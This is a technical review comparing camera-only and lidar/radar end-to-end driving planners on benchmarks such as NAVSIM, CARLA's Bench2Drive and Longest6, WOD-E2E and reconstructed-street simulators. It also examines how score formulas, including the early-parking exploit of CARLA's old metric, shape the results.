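Waymo's EMMA, a research model from October 2024, is probably the best-known vision-only planner built on a language model. It started from Google's Gemini, received no lidar or radar data, and wrote its path as text. Waymo reported record results on nuScenes, but the planning record was for low path error, which is weak evidence that EMMA planned well.

Waymo has moved on from EMMA, which used only cameras. The driving model it described in 2025 combines cameras with lidar and radar, although it still has a component, trained with Gemini, that interprets camera images. Other groups have continued with cameras alone and report their results on NAVSIM. Tian and colleagues list a NAVSIM score (PDMS) of 83.3 for Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with seven billion parameters, after fine-tuning for driving. The camera-only version of TransFuser is far smaller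 and scores slightly higher. ReCogDrive, which adds a diffusion decoder and reinforcement learning, reaches 90.8. General knowledge from text and images therefore seems to contribute little to PDMS by itself, though it may matter more for rare events, which NAVSIM was not designed to test.

### Adding lidar to the same network

A matched comparison is more informative than a leaderboard, and NAVSIM has had one since the beginning. Latent TransFuser is TransFuser with the lidar input replaced by values learned during training that carry no information about the scene. Dauner and colleagues trained each version three times. The lidar version averaged 83.9, with a spread of 0.4 between runs, and the camera version averaged 83.5, with a spread of 0.6. With only three runs each, the difference could easily be chance.

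The TransFuser experiments also show that lidar data can lower a network's score if the network uses it badly. The standard version uses lidar out to 32 metres. Cutting this to 16 metres in every direction lowered the score to 79.1, well below that of the version with no lidar. Extending the range to 64 metres also lowered the score, to 81.0. Dauner and colleagues suspect that changing the range made the network's extra training tasks, such as detecting nearby objects, too easy or too hard.

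A more recent comparison comes from Xu and colleagues and their video-predicting planner, DriveUniWAM. With one front camera it scores 90.5, and with lidar added it scores 91.0. (The 91.5 in the table includes further training on NAVSIM's score.) The sub-scores show where the half point comes from:

| DriveUniWAM | Collisions | On the road | Progress | Time to collision | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
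| Camera only | 98.9 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 | 90.5 |
| Camera and lidar | 99.0 | 97.7 | 85.6 | 96.3 | 91.0 |

Lidar hardly changed the collision score, and the time-to-collision score got slightly worse. The whole gain came from the progress score. Perhaps accurate distances let the model keep driving where it would otherwise have slowed or stopped, which would be a real benefit, though not the one people usually expect from lidar. But these are single results, and repeated training runs of TransFuser varied by about as much as the gain, so the gain may be noise.

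The gap is larger for DiffusionDrive, which scores 88.1 with lidar and 86.0 in a camera-only reproduction by Feng and colleagues. Some of that gap may exist because different teams trained the two versions. PRIX uses DiffusionDrive's decoder and the same type of image encoder but processes the image features differently, and it scores 87.8 without lidar. A better design can therefore make up most of the two points, although it might also improve a model that has lidar.

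Other changes to these models have made as much difference as lidar, or far more:

| Change | Gain in PDMS |
|---|---|
| Adding lidar to Latent TransFuser | 0.4 |
| Adding lidar to DriveUniWAM | 0.5 |
| Adding lidar to DiffusionDrive | 2.1 |
| Training camera-only DiffusionDrive on redrawn scenes | 3.2 |
| Encoding DriveUniWAM's inputs together instead of separately | 3.5 |
| Training PRIX to label objects and the road as well as plan | 17.4 |

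Xu and colleagues built a version of DriveUniWAM that processed camera and lidar data in separate streams, using the same total number of tokens. It scored 87.5, three points below the camera-only version. Fewer tokens were left for the image, so the model lost some visual detail. A carmaker with limited computing power in the car faces the same trade-off.

Lidar adds little on NAVSIM partly because the benchmark rarely tests long-range perception. NAVSIM scores four seconds of driving, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 56 metres, so apart from oncoming traffic, little beyond that distance can affect the score. Lidar's advantage over cameras in detecting objects is smallest at such short range. NAVSIM also filters out many scenes where holding a steady speed works well. This is a reasonable way to focus on difficult decisions, but it removes much of the fast, straight driving, and a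 car most needs accurate distances at high speed.

Rare events also have little effect on PDMS. If lidar prevented a collision in one scene in 1,000 and made no difference elsewhere, the score would rise by less than 0.1, much less than it varies between training runs.

### Planners that know where everything is

Another way to find out what better sensing could contribute is to give planners perfect information. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) tests planners that receive the recorded positions of all labelled objects and a detailed map. The two best, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, score 87.9 and 87.5 on NAVSIM, about the same as PRIX, which uses only images, and roughly six points below RAP-DINO.

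Feng and colleagues list a similar result for PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner that sets NAVSIM's standard for progress. Given the exact positions of other road users, it scores 89.1. It almost never leaves the road, but its collision score is only 94.6 and its time-to-collision score is 86.9. It still has to predict where those road users will go, which no distance sensor can measure.

This comparison doesn't show that RAP-DINO perceives the scene better than perfect sensors could. PLUTO and Diffusion Planner learned mainly by imitation, and a planner with exact positions might do much better if it also trained on NAVSIM's score. The labels are also incomplete. When *Bench2Drive-Plan* added a front camera, PLUTO rose to 89.5 and Diffusion Planner to 88.4. The images may have shown useful details that the labelled boxes, positions and velocities leave out, such as a brake light or an unlabelled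 object. But of the other three planners it tested, one improved and two got slightly worse.

These results show that the differences between models scoring above about 88 depend heavily on how the models plan and what they were trained on. If exact positions are not enough to reach 90, a sensor that makes positions somewhat more accurate is unlikely to add many points. A camera-only model can therefore match a lidar model on NAVSIM even if it locates objects less accurately, provided its errors are small enough for the slow, short-range manoeuvres in the test.

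### NAVSIM v2 and the effect of a deviation

The second version of NAVSIM has a broader score, EPDMS, and tests what happens after the car leaves the human driver's route. Other traffic can also react to the car. According to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), EPDMS adds checks on driving direction, traffic lights and lane keeping, and two further measures of comfort.

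The deviation test uses a harder set of scenes called navhard and has two stages. In the first, the model plans from real images, as before. In the second, it plans again from synthesised images that show the scene from nearby positions the car might have reached. The benchmark gives most weight to the positions closest to where the model's first path ended. Researchers generate the synthesised images in advance, so the test needs less computing than a full simulator, but the model replans only once.

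The same model gets very different numbers on the three tests:

| Model | v1 navtest (PDMS) | v2 navtest (EPDMS) | v2 navhard (EPDMS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 84.0 | 76.7 | |
| Latent TransFuser | 83.8 | | 23.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 84.5 | |
| PRIX | 87.8 | 84.2 | |
| DriveUniWAM, with lidar | 91.0 | 90.3 | |
| RAP-DINO | 93.8 | | 36.9 |

Even scores with the same name may not be comparable. Wozniak and colleagues report an EPDMS of 90.3 for the human drivers on navtest, while Xu and colleagues report 94.5, although both list identical sub-scores. The two teams must have combined the sub-scores differently or copied totals from sources that did. DriveUniWAM's score of 90.3 therefore either equals the human score or is 4.2 points below it, depending on the table. PRIX and DiffusionDrive are again only 0.3 points apart, but their scores also come from different papers.

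The navhard results better show how fragile these models are. RAP-DINO scores 97.1 for avoiding collisions and 94.7 for lane keeping on the real images of the first stage, but 83.2 and 52.3 on the synthesised images of the second. Latent TransFuser's collision score drops further, from 96.2 to 77.8. RAP-DINO may have held up better partly because it trained on redrawn scenes that included displaced cars. Flaws in the synthesised images may explain some of the decline, but much of it is to be expected from models that learned mostly from drivers who stayed on course.

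Both of these models use only cameras, so their results don't show whether lidar would help a car recover. Testing that would require synthesising laser echoes as well as images, both realistically enough to avoid giving either type of model an unfair advantage.

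## Do they match in simulated traffic?

In simulated traffic, where a model's mistakes change what it sees next, cameras alone do worse than the same cameras with lidar or radar. The best matched comparison comes from CARLA, a driving simulator, where adding either lidar or radar raised one model's score on long routes from 43 to 52 out of 100. Yet models with a single camera have won CARLA contests against models with lidar, because training and design can affect the score more than sensors do.

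### The driving score

CARLA gives a model a route through a town and records how far it gets and which rules it breaks. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* define the driving score for one route as

driving score = R × P

where R is the percentage of the route completed and P starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies P by 0.5, hitting a vehicle by 0.6, hitting a fixed object by 0.65, running a red light by 0.7 and running a stop sign by 0.8. A car that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light therefore scores

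100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42

The overall score is the average over all routes.

Because the penalties multiply, a car that keeps hitting things can score higher on a long route by stopping early. CARLA's official test routes are 7 to 10 km long. On a 10 km route, a car that hits one vehicle per kilometre scores 100 × 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6, if it finishes, but 20 × 0.6², or 7.2, if it parks after 2 km. Contest entrants noticed this and programmed their cars to stop early, so CARLA changed the formula in March 2025. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, P is 1 / (1 + the sum of the penalties), and the penalties are now 0.7 for hitting a vehicle and 0.4 for running a red light. The car in the first example would score 100 / 2.1, or 47.6. The car that hits a vehicle every kilometre would score 12.5 if it finished and 8.3 if it parked after 2 km. The results below all use the older, multiplying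 formula.

### Short and long routes

Researchers mostly report results on two benchmarks in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with a single hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road or a car cutting in. Its success rate is the share of routes that the car completes without an infraction. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), Bench2Drive leaves out CARLA's penalty for driving too slowly, so cautious driving does little to lower the score. Longest6 v2 has 36 routes of about 2 km in six towns, each with between five and 21 hazards, according to *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

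The same model can score very differently on the two, partly because penalties multiply. Suppose a car has a 10% chance of hitting a vehicle at each hazard and otherwise drives perfectly. A collision multiplies its score by 0.6, so each hazard multiplies its expected score by 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.96. The car averages 96 with one hazard and 42 with 21, although it drives equally well in both cases.

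Arithmetic is only part of the explanation. Two vision-only models, HiP-AD and SimLingo, score 86.8 and 85.1 on Bench2Drive but 7 and 22 on Longest6 v2. A longer route gives the car more chances to end its run early, since CARLA stops the run if the car strays more than 30 metres from its route or stands still for three minutes. On Longest6 v2, HiP-AD completes only 56% of the distance on average, and SimLingo 70%.

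Navigation also differs. CARLA guides the car with target points up to 200 metres apart, so on a 150-metre route the next point is often the destination. Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, recognised that training only on such routes would leave their model unprepared for longer ones, so they added routes with three hazards each. HiP-AD, by contrast, learned from a dataset designed for Bench2Drive.

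### An expert that sees what the learner sees

Most CARLA models learn from a privileged expert, which knows where everything in the simulator is. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model with ordinary sensors can imitate such an expert. Their learner, TransFuser v5, uses a camera and lidar. Its usual expert, PDM-Lite, reacts to people the learner cannot see and drives through tight gaps in traffic because it knows every vehicle's exact speed.

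The team wrote a new expert, also called LEAD, that ignores people and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view. It also brakes for nearby hazards even when its calculations predict no collision, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming cars when it turns across their path. When the team trained the same network on the same amount of data from the new expert, the network's score on Longest6 v2 rose from 22.5 to 34.1. The new expert is easier to imitate but drives no better than the old one, as both score 73 on that benchmark.

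Nguyen and colleagues also made two changes to how the model uses target points. TransFuser v5 used the next point only at the end, in a small network that adjusted the finished path. The car tended to steer straight at the point, even if an obstacle was in the way. Nguyen and colleagues removed this network and instead fed the point in alongside the features of the scene. They also added the previous and following points as inputs. They called the new model TransFuser v6.

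| Version | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5, old expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| New expert | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point fed in earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |

The one drawback of the changes was that the car left its route more often, because steering toward the next point had also brought it back after a mistake.

Better examples and directions nearly doubled the score on long routes, with the same sensors in all four versions. The new expert raised the Bench2Drive score by only 1.4 points.

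### The same network with different sensors

Nguyen and colleagues then trained versions of TransFuser v6 with several sets of sensors on a larger dataset, 73 hours of driving instead of 40. They trained each version three times, and the figures after ± show how much the results varied.

| Cameras | Lidar | Radar | Image encoder | Bench2Drive score | Bench2Drive success | Longest6 v2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
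| 360° | No | No | ResNet-34 | 91.6 ± 0.7 | 79.5% | 43 ± 1 |
| 360° | Yes | No | ResNet-34 | 94.7 ± 0.6 | 85.6% | 52 ± 7 |
| 360° | No | Yes | ResNet-34 | 94.2 ± 0.7 | 85.3% | 52 ± 1 |
| 360° | Yes | Yes | ResNet-34 | 95.0 ± 0.7 | 84.3% | 54 ± 5 |
| 140° | Yes | Yes | ResNet-34 | 94.7 ± 0.7 | 82.1% | 57 ± 3 |
| 140° | Yes | Yes | RegNetY-032 | 95.2 ± 0.3 | 86.8% | 62 ± 1 |

The first four rows are a matched comparison, except that the radar versions include a small extra network that turns radar detections into objects. The table suggests that a car gains a lot from adding either lidar or radar to its cameras, but little more from having both. On Bench2Drive, the camera-only version fails about 45 of the 220 routes and the version with added lidar fails about 32. Adding radar as well brings no clear improvement. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the results slightly differently, concluding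 that cameras with both lidar and radar work best.

On long routes, radar's nine-point gain is more certain than lidar's, because the three lidar models differed so much from one another.

The same modest advantage at each hazard, compounded over a long drive, could explain why the gain from lidar and radar looks three times as large on Longest6 v2 as on Bench2Drive. If each hazard multiplies the score by 0.916 with cameras alone and by 0.947 with lidar, as the Bench2Drive scores suggest, ten hazards would reduce a score of 100 to 42 and 58 respectively. That gap is at least as large as the one on Longest6 v2.

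The team reported two changes only for models that also had lidar and radar. Narrowing the cameras' view from 360° to a forward 140° did no harm and may have helped, and the stronger RegNetY-032 encoder added five points. A better encoder might help a camera-only model most, since it has to get all its distances from images, so the gap between the best possible versions with and without lidar and radar could be smaller than nine points.

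### Why single-camera models have won contests

The best-known win by a camera-only model came in the 2024 CARLA contest. *CarLLaVA* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the winner, a model from Wayve and the University of Tübingen that used one front camera and scored 6.87 on the official routes. The runner-up, TransFuser v5, used a camera and lidar and scored 5.18.

CarLLaVA's lead was less certain than it looked. When the team submitted the same model three times, it scored 5.5, 6.8 and 5.3. It was also one of the entries that stopped early, parking after about 2,100 metres. When the team set it to park after 1,800 metres, it scored only 4.49, below the lidar model. The score also depended on an image encoder already trained on a huge collection of captioned pictures, and fell to 2.71 when a ResNet-34 replaced it. The contest showed that a model with a single camera could win, but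 the result is little evidence of what lidar would have added to CarLLaVA.

SimLingo, the same group's next model, can also describe the scene and explain its actions in words. It scored 85.1 on Bench2Drive, slightly ahead of TransFuser v5, which learned from the same expert, and the two are about level on Longest6 v2. Renz and colleagues also retrained TCP, an older camera-only model, on their own data, and it scored 45.7. They then raised its score to 63.5 without changing the network or the sensors, by retuning the controller, the short program that turns a planned path into steering and pedal commands.

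Single-camera models have improved quickly since then. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that SimLingo drove better on 14.5% of Bench2Drive routes when it wrote out its reasoning, and worse on 23.6%. They added a tiny network that decides at each frame whether SimLingo should write anything, which raised SimLingo's score from 85.1 to 90.6.

Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a similar single-camera model in 64 copies of CARLA at once. The model learned to make small corrections to the paths it had already learned by imitation. Over 100 million steps, which took about six days, its Longest6 v2 score rose from 18.4 to 39.9.

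| Model | Sensors | Bench2Drive | Longest6 v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiP-AD | Cameras, all round | 86.8 | 7 |
| SimLingo | One camera | 85.1 | 22 |
| TransFuser v5 | Camera, lidar | 83.5 | 23 |
| BLUE | One camera | 90.6 | 36 |
| CLEAR | One camera | 86.8 | 39.9 |
| TransFuser v6, cameras only | Cameras, all round | 91.6 | 43 |
| TransFuser v6, best version | Cameras, lidar, radar | 95.2 | 62 |

This table ranks models, so it can't isolate the effect of their sensors. On long routes, the vision-only TransFuser v6 scores 20 points higher than its lidar-equipped predecessor, but lower than its own versions with lidar or radar. Rankings also depend on who runs the test and which models they include. Shi and colleagues give SimLingo 13.1 on Longest6 v2, while Nguyen and colleagues give it 22. That difference is as large as the gain from lidar. Ling and colleagues rank BLUE first on Bench2Drive,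 but their table omits TransFuser v6.

### More evidence on radar and exact positions

A second experiment favours radar. In *SpaRC-AD*, Wolters, Gilg and colleagues (2025) added five radars to a model based on SparseDrive, a camera-only planner. On a subset of ten Bench2Drive routes, the driving score rose from 39.9 to 55.6 and the success rate from 10% (one route) to 30% (three routes). The sample is small, and the comparison is not strictly matched because another team trained the version of SparseDrive they used.

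Their results on real recordings make the gain more believable. On nuScenes, radar cut the average error in estimating other road users' speeds from 0.26 to 0.17 metres per second. Knowing how fast a car is approaching should help a planner decide whether to pull out in front of it, and several of Bench2Drive's hazards require that kind of decision.

*Bench2Drive-Plan* suggests the opposite, at least for weaker planners. When its developers gave the camera-based VAD the exact positions of everything around it, VAD's score rose only from 44.3 to 48.8. When they replaced PLUTO's exact positions with features from cameras, PLUTO's score fell only from 64.7 to 61.4. Changing how VAD represents its path, weights its training errors and filters out doubtful objects added 12 points, far more than perfect perception did.

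These planners make so many other mistakes that better sensing can't help them much. TransFuser v6 plans far better, so inaccurate perception probably causes a larger share of its remaining errors. The two experts still score only 73 on Longest6 v2, even with exact knowledge of the scene. Adding both lidar and radar to camera-only TransFuser v6 recovers 11 of the 30 points between it and the experts.

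### How the simulator could favour one side

CARLA's cameras, lidar and radar are all imitations, and their flaws could bias the comparison in either direction.

CARLA's images are probably poorer than real ones. In *Bench2Drive-Plan*, adding a front camera helped three of the five planners on NAVSIM's real images but made four of the five slightly worse in CARLA. CARLA may not render the small details that make real images useful, which would put cameras at a disadvantage. But it also uses the same limited set of car and pedestrian models in training and testing. A network can learn their exact heights, which makes it easier to judge distance from size than on a real street.

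CARLA calculates lidar echoes from the exact shapes of the objects in the scene. A real lidar also picks up stray echoes from spray and may get almost nothing back from a dark, distant car, so the simulation probably makes lidar look better than it is. The effect on radar is harder to judge. Wolters and colleagues warn that CARLA simplifies how radar works and that Bench2Drive places the sensors poorly. The simulator may help radar by leaving out false echoes from guardrails and tunnels, but the official contest handicaps it by limiting its range to 100 metres, less than half that of many real units.

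Simulated traffic follows scripts, and the same kinds of hazard appear in training and testing. A model that recognises the start of a script can brake before it has measured anything precisely, which would make accurate sensors look less valuable than they are. Nguyen and colleagues also ran their sensor tests in towns where the models had trained.

Some of what a model learns in CARLA carries over to real images. Adding CARLA data to the training of a camera-only TransFuser v6 raised its NAVSIM score from 85.4 to 86.4. The nine-point gain in the sensor experiment shows that distance and speed measurements can help a planner in traffic, but nobody has repeated that experiment on a real road, so it doesn't show how many crashes the measurements would prevent.

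### Tests in reconstructed streets

Some simulators reconstruct scenes from real drives instead of using computer-drawn streets. *AETHER* (2026) runs closed-loop tests in 55 reconstructed nuScenes scenes, with models that use different sensors. UniAD and VAD use six cameras, Latent TransFuser uses three, and GaussianFusion uses four cameras and simulated lidar.

This is still not a matched comparison. The four models have different networks, and UniAD and VAD trained on nuScenes itself, while the other two trained on another dataset. GaussianFusion could do worse than VAD because the streets are unfamiliar, or better because of its design.

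A public contest in 2026 used another reconstruction-based simulator, NVIDIA's AlpaSim. The organisers supplied Latent TransFuser as a starting point, and *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) describes an entry built on it. A matched test would need a second version of such a model, trained the same way but given realistic simulated lidar.

Even that test would not cover long drives if it used nuScenes, where a scene lasts about 20 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels less than 300 metres in that time, which is closer to the length of a Bench2Drive route than to the 2 km routes where small differences between sensors add up.

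## Do they cope with new places, new cameras and rare events?

Vision-only models drive worse on streets they have not seen. Some also fail badly when their cameras are moved to a different position, although training on varied viewpoints prevents most of that drop in performance. In rare events, the leading models usually plan a path close to one that human raters accept, but the scoring is too coarse to show whether the car would avoid a crash. Lidar or radar should help with some of these failures, but many others come from what the network learned and also occur in models with lidar.

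### Streets the model has seen before

Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of NAVSIM's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. They divided NAVSIM's four cities into separate districts for training and testing, and trained each model twice, once on the original split and once on the new one. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. The version trained on the original split had usually seen the same street on another drive, while the other had not.

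| Model | Sensors | PDMS, original training | PDMS, separate districts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras, lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | None | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

The original version of DiffusionDrive was 6.9 points better where one of its training drives had passed, but only 0.7 points better elsewhere. This suggests that its advantage came mostly from having learned those particular streets rather than from driving better in general. Its predicted maps also showed roads outside every camera's view almost as accurately as visible ones, which supports this explanation.

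Most of the drop in score came from outright failures. DrivoR scored zero in 5.5% of scenes, up from 2.7%. In one Las Vegas scene, a hotel driveway curves sharply left. The versions of DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser that had trained on that street followed the curve, but those trained elsewhere turned too little, and one hit a parked car.

DiffusionDrive, the model with lidar, lost the most, even though lidar measures kerbs and walls directly, which might help on an unfamiliar street. Its planner is also different, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lidar. Still, all three losses are larger than the 0.4 to 2.1 points that lidar added on NAVSIM, so those gains are weak evidence of which sensors work better in a new town.

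To test how much knowledge of a street helps a planner, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres. The planner could not see the current traffic, but it scored 91.1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored features. It drove more cautiously, and the car's initial speed and acceleration often showed that the human driver had begun to brake. The same substitution reduced performance much more on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test.

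Löwens and colleagues nevertheless doubt that ordinary models memorise places. When they removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, its score on NAVSIM's navhard test did not fall. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, and the scores fell by about 11 points in Pittsburgh and by less than one point elsewhere. Both results may be right. A memorised path may be less useful in navhard's synthesised views, and DrivoR's score also fell less than the other models' scores in the test with separate districts.

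### From one city to another

The nuScenes recordings come from Boston, where traffic drives on the right, and Singapore, where it drives on the left. *RoCA* (2025) trained the camera-based model VAD on the Boston recordings and tested it on those from Singapore. It also added a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from similar known examples. With this addition, the collision rate in Singapore was 0.211%, less than half the rate of VAD alone. Lidar would not help a car determine which side of the road to use or how local drivers merge, which means that much of the problem is deciding how to drive.

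Poh and colleagues also divided nuScenes into separate districts. The path error of the camera-only SparseDrive rose by 25%, from 0.61 to 0.76 metres, but its collision rate rose almost tenfold, from 0.08% to 0.79%. A small increase in average path error can come with a large increase in collisions, because a few centimetres can determine whether a car hits a parked van.

*VITAL* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a planner with one front camera on NAVSIM and tested it on nuScenes without retraining. The planner's average path error was 1.01 metres and its collision rate was 0.07%, compared with 1.03 metres and 0.31% for UniAD, which had been trained on nuScenes. This shows that the planner can handle a different dataset and different cameras. It is weaker evidence that the planner can handle new places, because both datasets include drives in Boston and Singapore.

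*RoCA*'s comparison also includes Zhai and colleagues' network, which uses no images. On a targeted subset of nuScenes scenes, this network had a smaller path error than UniAD (1.13 metres against 1.59) but collided about three times as often (1.40% of cases against 0.47%). UniAD did not receive the car's speed in this comparison, which probably explains much of its larger path error.

Some skills transfer between cities. *Dash2Sim* used dashcam video of roadworks in 17 US cities to test OneVL, a planner built on a language model. Training OneVL on clips from Los Angeles alone reduced its path error in most of the cities. Cones and barriers look much the same everywhere, so roadworks may be an easier case than junctions. The test measured agreement with a recorded path, so it does not show that the model could drive through the roadworks.

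### Moving the cameras

A carmaker that uses the same driving network in a hatchback and a van has to mount the cameras at different heights, which changes how an object's position in the image relates to its distance. If a network estimates distance from where an object meets the ground and has learned with a camera 1.5 metres high, raising the camera to 2.5 metres makes its estimates 40% too short. It would estimate that a pedestrian 50 metres away is only 30 metres away.

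Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, compared planners on nuScenes images re-rendered as if the cameras had moved. The models had trained only with the original camera positions, except VR-Drive, which also trained on images rendered from random viewpoints. The table gives the average path error in metres:

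| Model | Original | 1 m higher | 0.7 m lower | Shifted 1 m lengthwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | 0.61 | 0.87 | 1.01 | 1.27 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.57 | 1.46 | 1.21 | 1.57 |
| World4Drive | 0.48 | 1.06 | 5.01 | 7.10 |
| World4Drive with added 3D features | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 6.61 |
| VR-Drive | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| No images | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The last row is another reason not to rank planners by path error. The changes within each row are more informative because only the camera view differs. VR-Drive's performance drops very little, so varied training viewpoints are the best remedy here. Tilting the cameras hurt performance less than shifting them.

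Hashimoto and colleagues tried to avoid rendering extra views by adding features from DA3, a large network already trained to estimate three-dimensional geometry. This helped when the cameras moved up or down but hardly at all when they moved along the length of the car. To find out why, the team gave the planner the original camera positions with images from the shifted cameras. The error fell from 6.61 to 0.51 metres. The planner had trained with a single set of camera positions, so it performed worse with the correct new positions than with the incorrect old ones.

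Better distance measurements would not fix that fault. The University of Tartu's tests with a moved lidar showed that lidar has a similar problem.

Engineers can also adapt the input without changing the planner. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) ran the Alpamayo 1.5 driving model on images from Waymo's cars, whose cameras and dimensions differ from those of the cars it was trained on. Fixed geometric rules converted the images to the view used in the model's training and adjusted its planned path to suit Waymo's vehicle.

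Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, inserted a small layer that translates the features of a new perception network into those that an existing policy takes as input. In their hardest case, they connected a perception network trained on nuScenes to a policy trained in CARLA. The combination kept more than 91% of the original driving score, and adapting it took 0.91 hours instead of 22.18. A carmaker would still have to test the result, since the drop in score could reflect serious failures.

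A network can also adapt while the car is moving. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, compare where the network predicted the car would be with where it went, and use the difference to adjust about 0.1% of the parameters. In tests with degraded images, this recovered 36% of the lost path accuracy but only 9% of the lost PDMS. In the nuScenes tests, a human had driven the car, so its actual position was a good target. If the network were driving, that target would be the result of its own decisions.

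### Background shortcuts

A network can also fail in a new place because it has learned to react to the scenery. This is the same causal confusion as in the dashboard light example. Suppose drivers in the training recordings slow for a half-hidden junction that always has a row of poplars behind it. The junction and the trees predict braking equally well, so training does not favour the junction over the trees. In another town, the network may slow for poplars beside a fast, clear road and fail to slow for a junction without them.

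Removing the background sounds easy, but Zhang, Parkhimchyk and colleagues (2026), in *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*, found that masking the sky, plants and buildings brought no gain. The encoder's attention layers had already mixed information about them into every token. The team therefore split each token into a larger number of channels and measured how active each channel was on background patches (b) and on patches that matter for driving (r):

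score = (b − r) / (b + r)

Training pushes the network to close channels with above-median scores and subtract their contribution, while a second training target preserves information about roads, vehicles, pedestrians, signs and lights. The method improved all six models tested, by 0.3 to 1.0 points on navhard. Teaching DrivoR to produce similar features for scenes with similar traffic and routes gave a larger gain of 1.4 points. These gains are small, so either such shortcuts do little harm to performance on this benchmark or the methods remove only some of them.

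Adding lidar might weaken a few shortcuts, such as those based on the colour of the sky, which lidar does not record. But a network could still learn shortcuts from the shapes of trees and buildings, which lidar does record, and from the images if it also has cameras.

### Waymo's collection of rare events

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo released to supply the rare events missing from ordinary benchmarks. The dataset has 4,021 clips, each 20 seconds long, with images from eight cameras and no lidar or radar data.

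The team used hand-written rules and a language model to search Waymo's driving logs for categories such as debris, cyclists, roadworks and vehicles cutting in. In one sample of 6.4 million miles, the search selected 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept roughly 30% of that, so the final events make up about 0.03% of driving. The rules rely on Waymo's automatic labels for objects and their movements, so the search may miss some events that the labelling software failed to recognise.

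There is rarely one correct response to a mattress on the road, so Waymo asked trained raters to choose three possible five-second paths for each scene and score them from 0 to 10. The raters deduct two points for a major fault, such as an unsafe or illegal move, and one for a minor fault, such as needless braking. A model's path then earns, for each rated path,

score = s × 0.1^max(0, m − 1)

where s is the human rating and m is the larger of two ratios: the error along the road divided by its tolerance, and the sideways error divided by its tolerance. For a car travelling at 40 km/h or more, the tolerances after three seconds are four metres along the road and one metre sideways. After five seconds they are 7.2 and 1.8 metres. The benchmark uses the best match among the three paths, averages the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

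Suppose the top-rated path scores 10 and stops the car two metres before the pedestrian by the van. A model that stops three metres further along would hit the pedestrian but also score 10, because three metres is within the tolerance. If the model is six metres too far along after three seconds, m is 1.5 and the score for that moment is 3.2. The rating is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model chooses the right kind of manoeuvre, but a poor test of the accuracy in distance that lidar provides.

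Among the 2025 challenge entries that Xu and colleagues describe, Poutine, a vision-language model, scored highest with 7.99. The others ranged from 7.54 to 7.78. Poutine used the rating itself as a reward in reinforcement learning, much as the top NAVSIM models train on PDMS. By October 2026, a score of 7.84 was still enough for a place among the ten best published methods, according to *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?*

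The dataset cannot show what lidar or radar would add to these results. Their physical strengths suggest that it depends on the event:

| Rare event | Main difficulty | Would lidar or radar help? |
|---|---|---|
| Large box on a motorway | Locating it early enough | Yes, especially lidar |
| Pedestrian in poor visibility | Detecting the person | Often |
| Car cutting across the lane | Estimating its speed | Yes, especially radar |
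| Worker directing traffic by hand | Understanding the gesture | Very little |
| Fire engine blocking the road | Deciding how to proceed | Very little |

Complex junctions still seem difficult after extra training. *OpenLongTail* (2026) added real and synthetic footage of rare events to a model's training and tested it in NVIDIA's AlpaSim simulator. Two of its best versions had no collisions in the tests with cyclists, unusual vehicles or roadworks, but each collided in 12.5% of the tests at complex junctions. That rate is exactly one in eight, which may mean there were few test scenes, so the collision-free results are only mildly reassuring.

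### What happens as the training data grows

Developers with large fleets hope that more driving data will solve these problems. NVIDIA tested this with a simple model that used one front camera. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained it on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries, and tested it in regions absent from the training data. Their measure was the error in the car's predicted position after three seconds. Relative to the 16-hour model, it followed

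E = 0.543 + 1.358 x^(−0.396)

where x is the number of hours. Each doubling of the data removes about 24% of the second term, but the first term never shrinks. At 8,192 hours, E is about 0.58, so even unlimited data of the same kind would reduce the error by only another 6% or 7%. The team estimated that a 5% improvement would take a further 273,000 hours.

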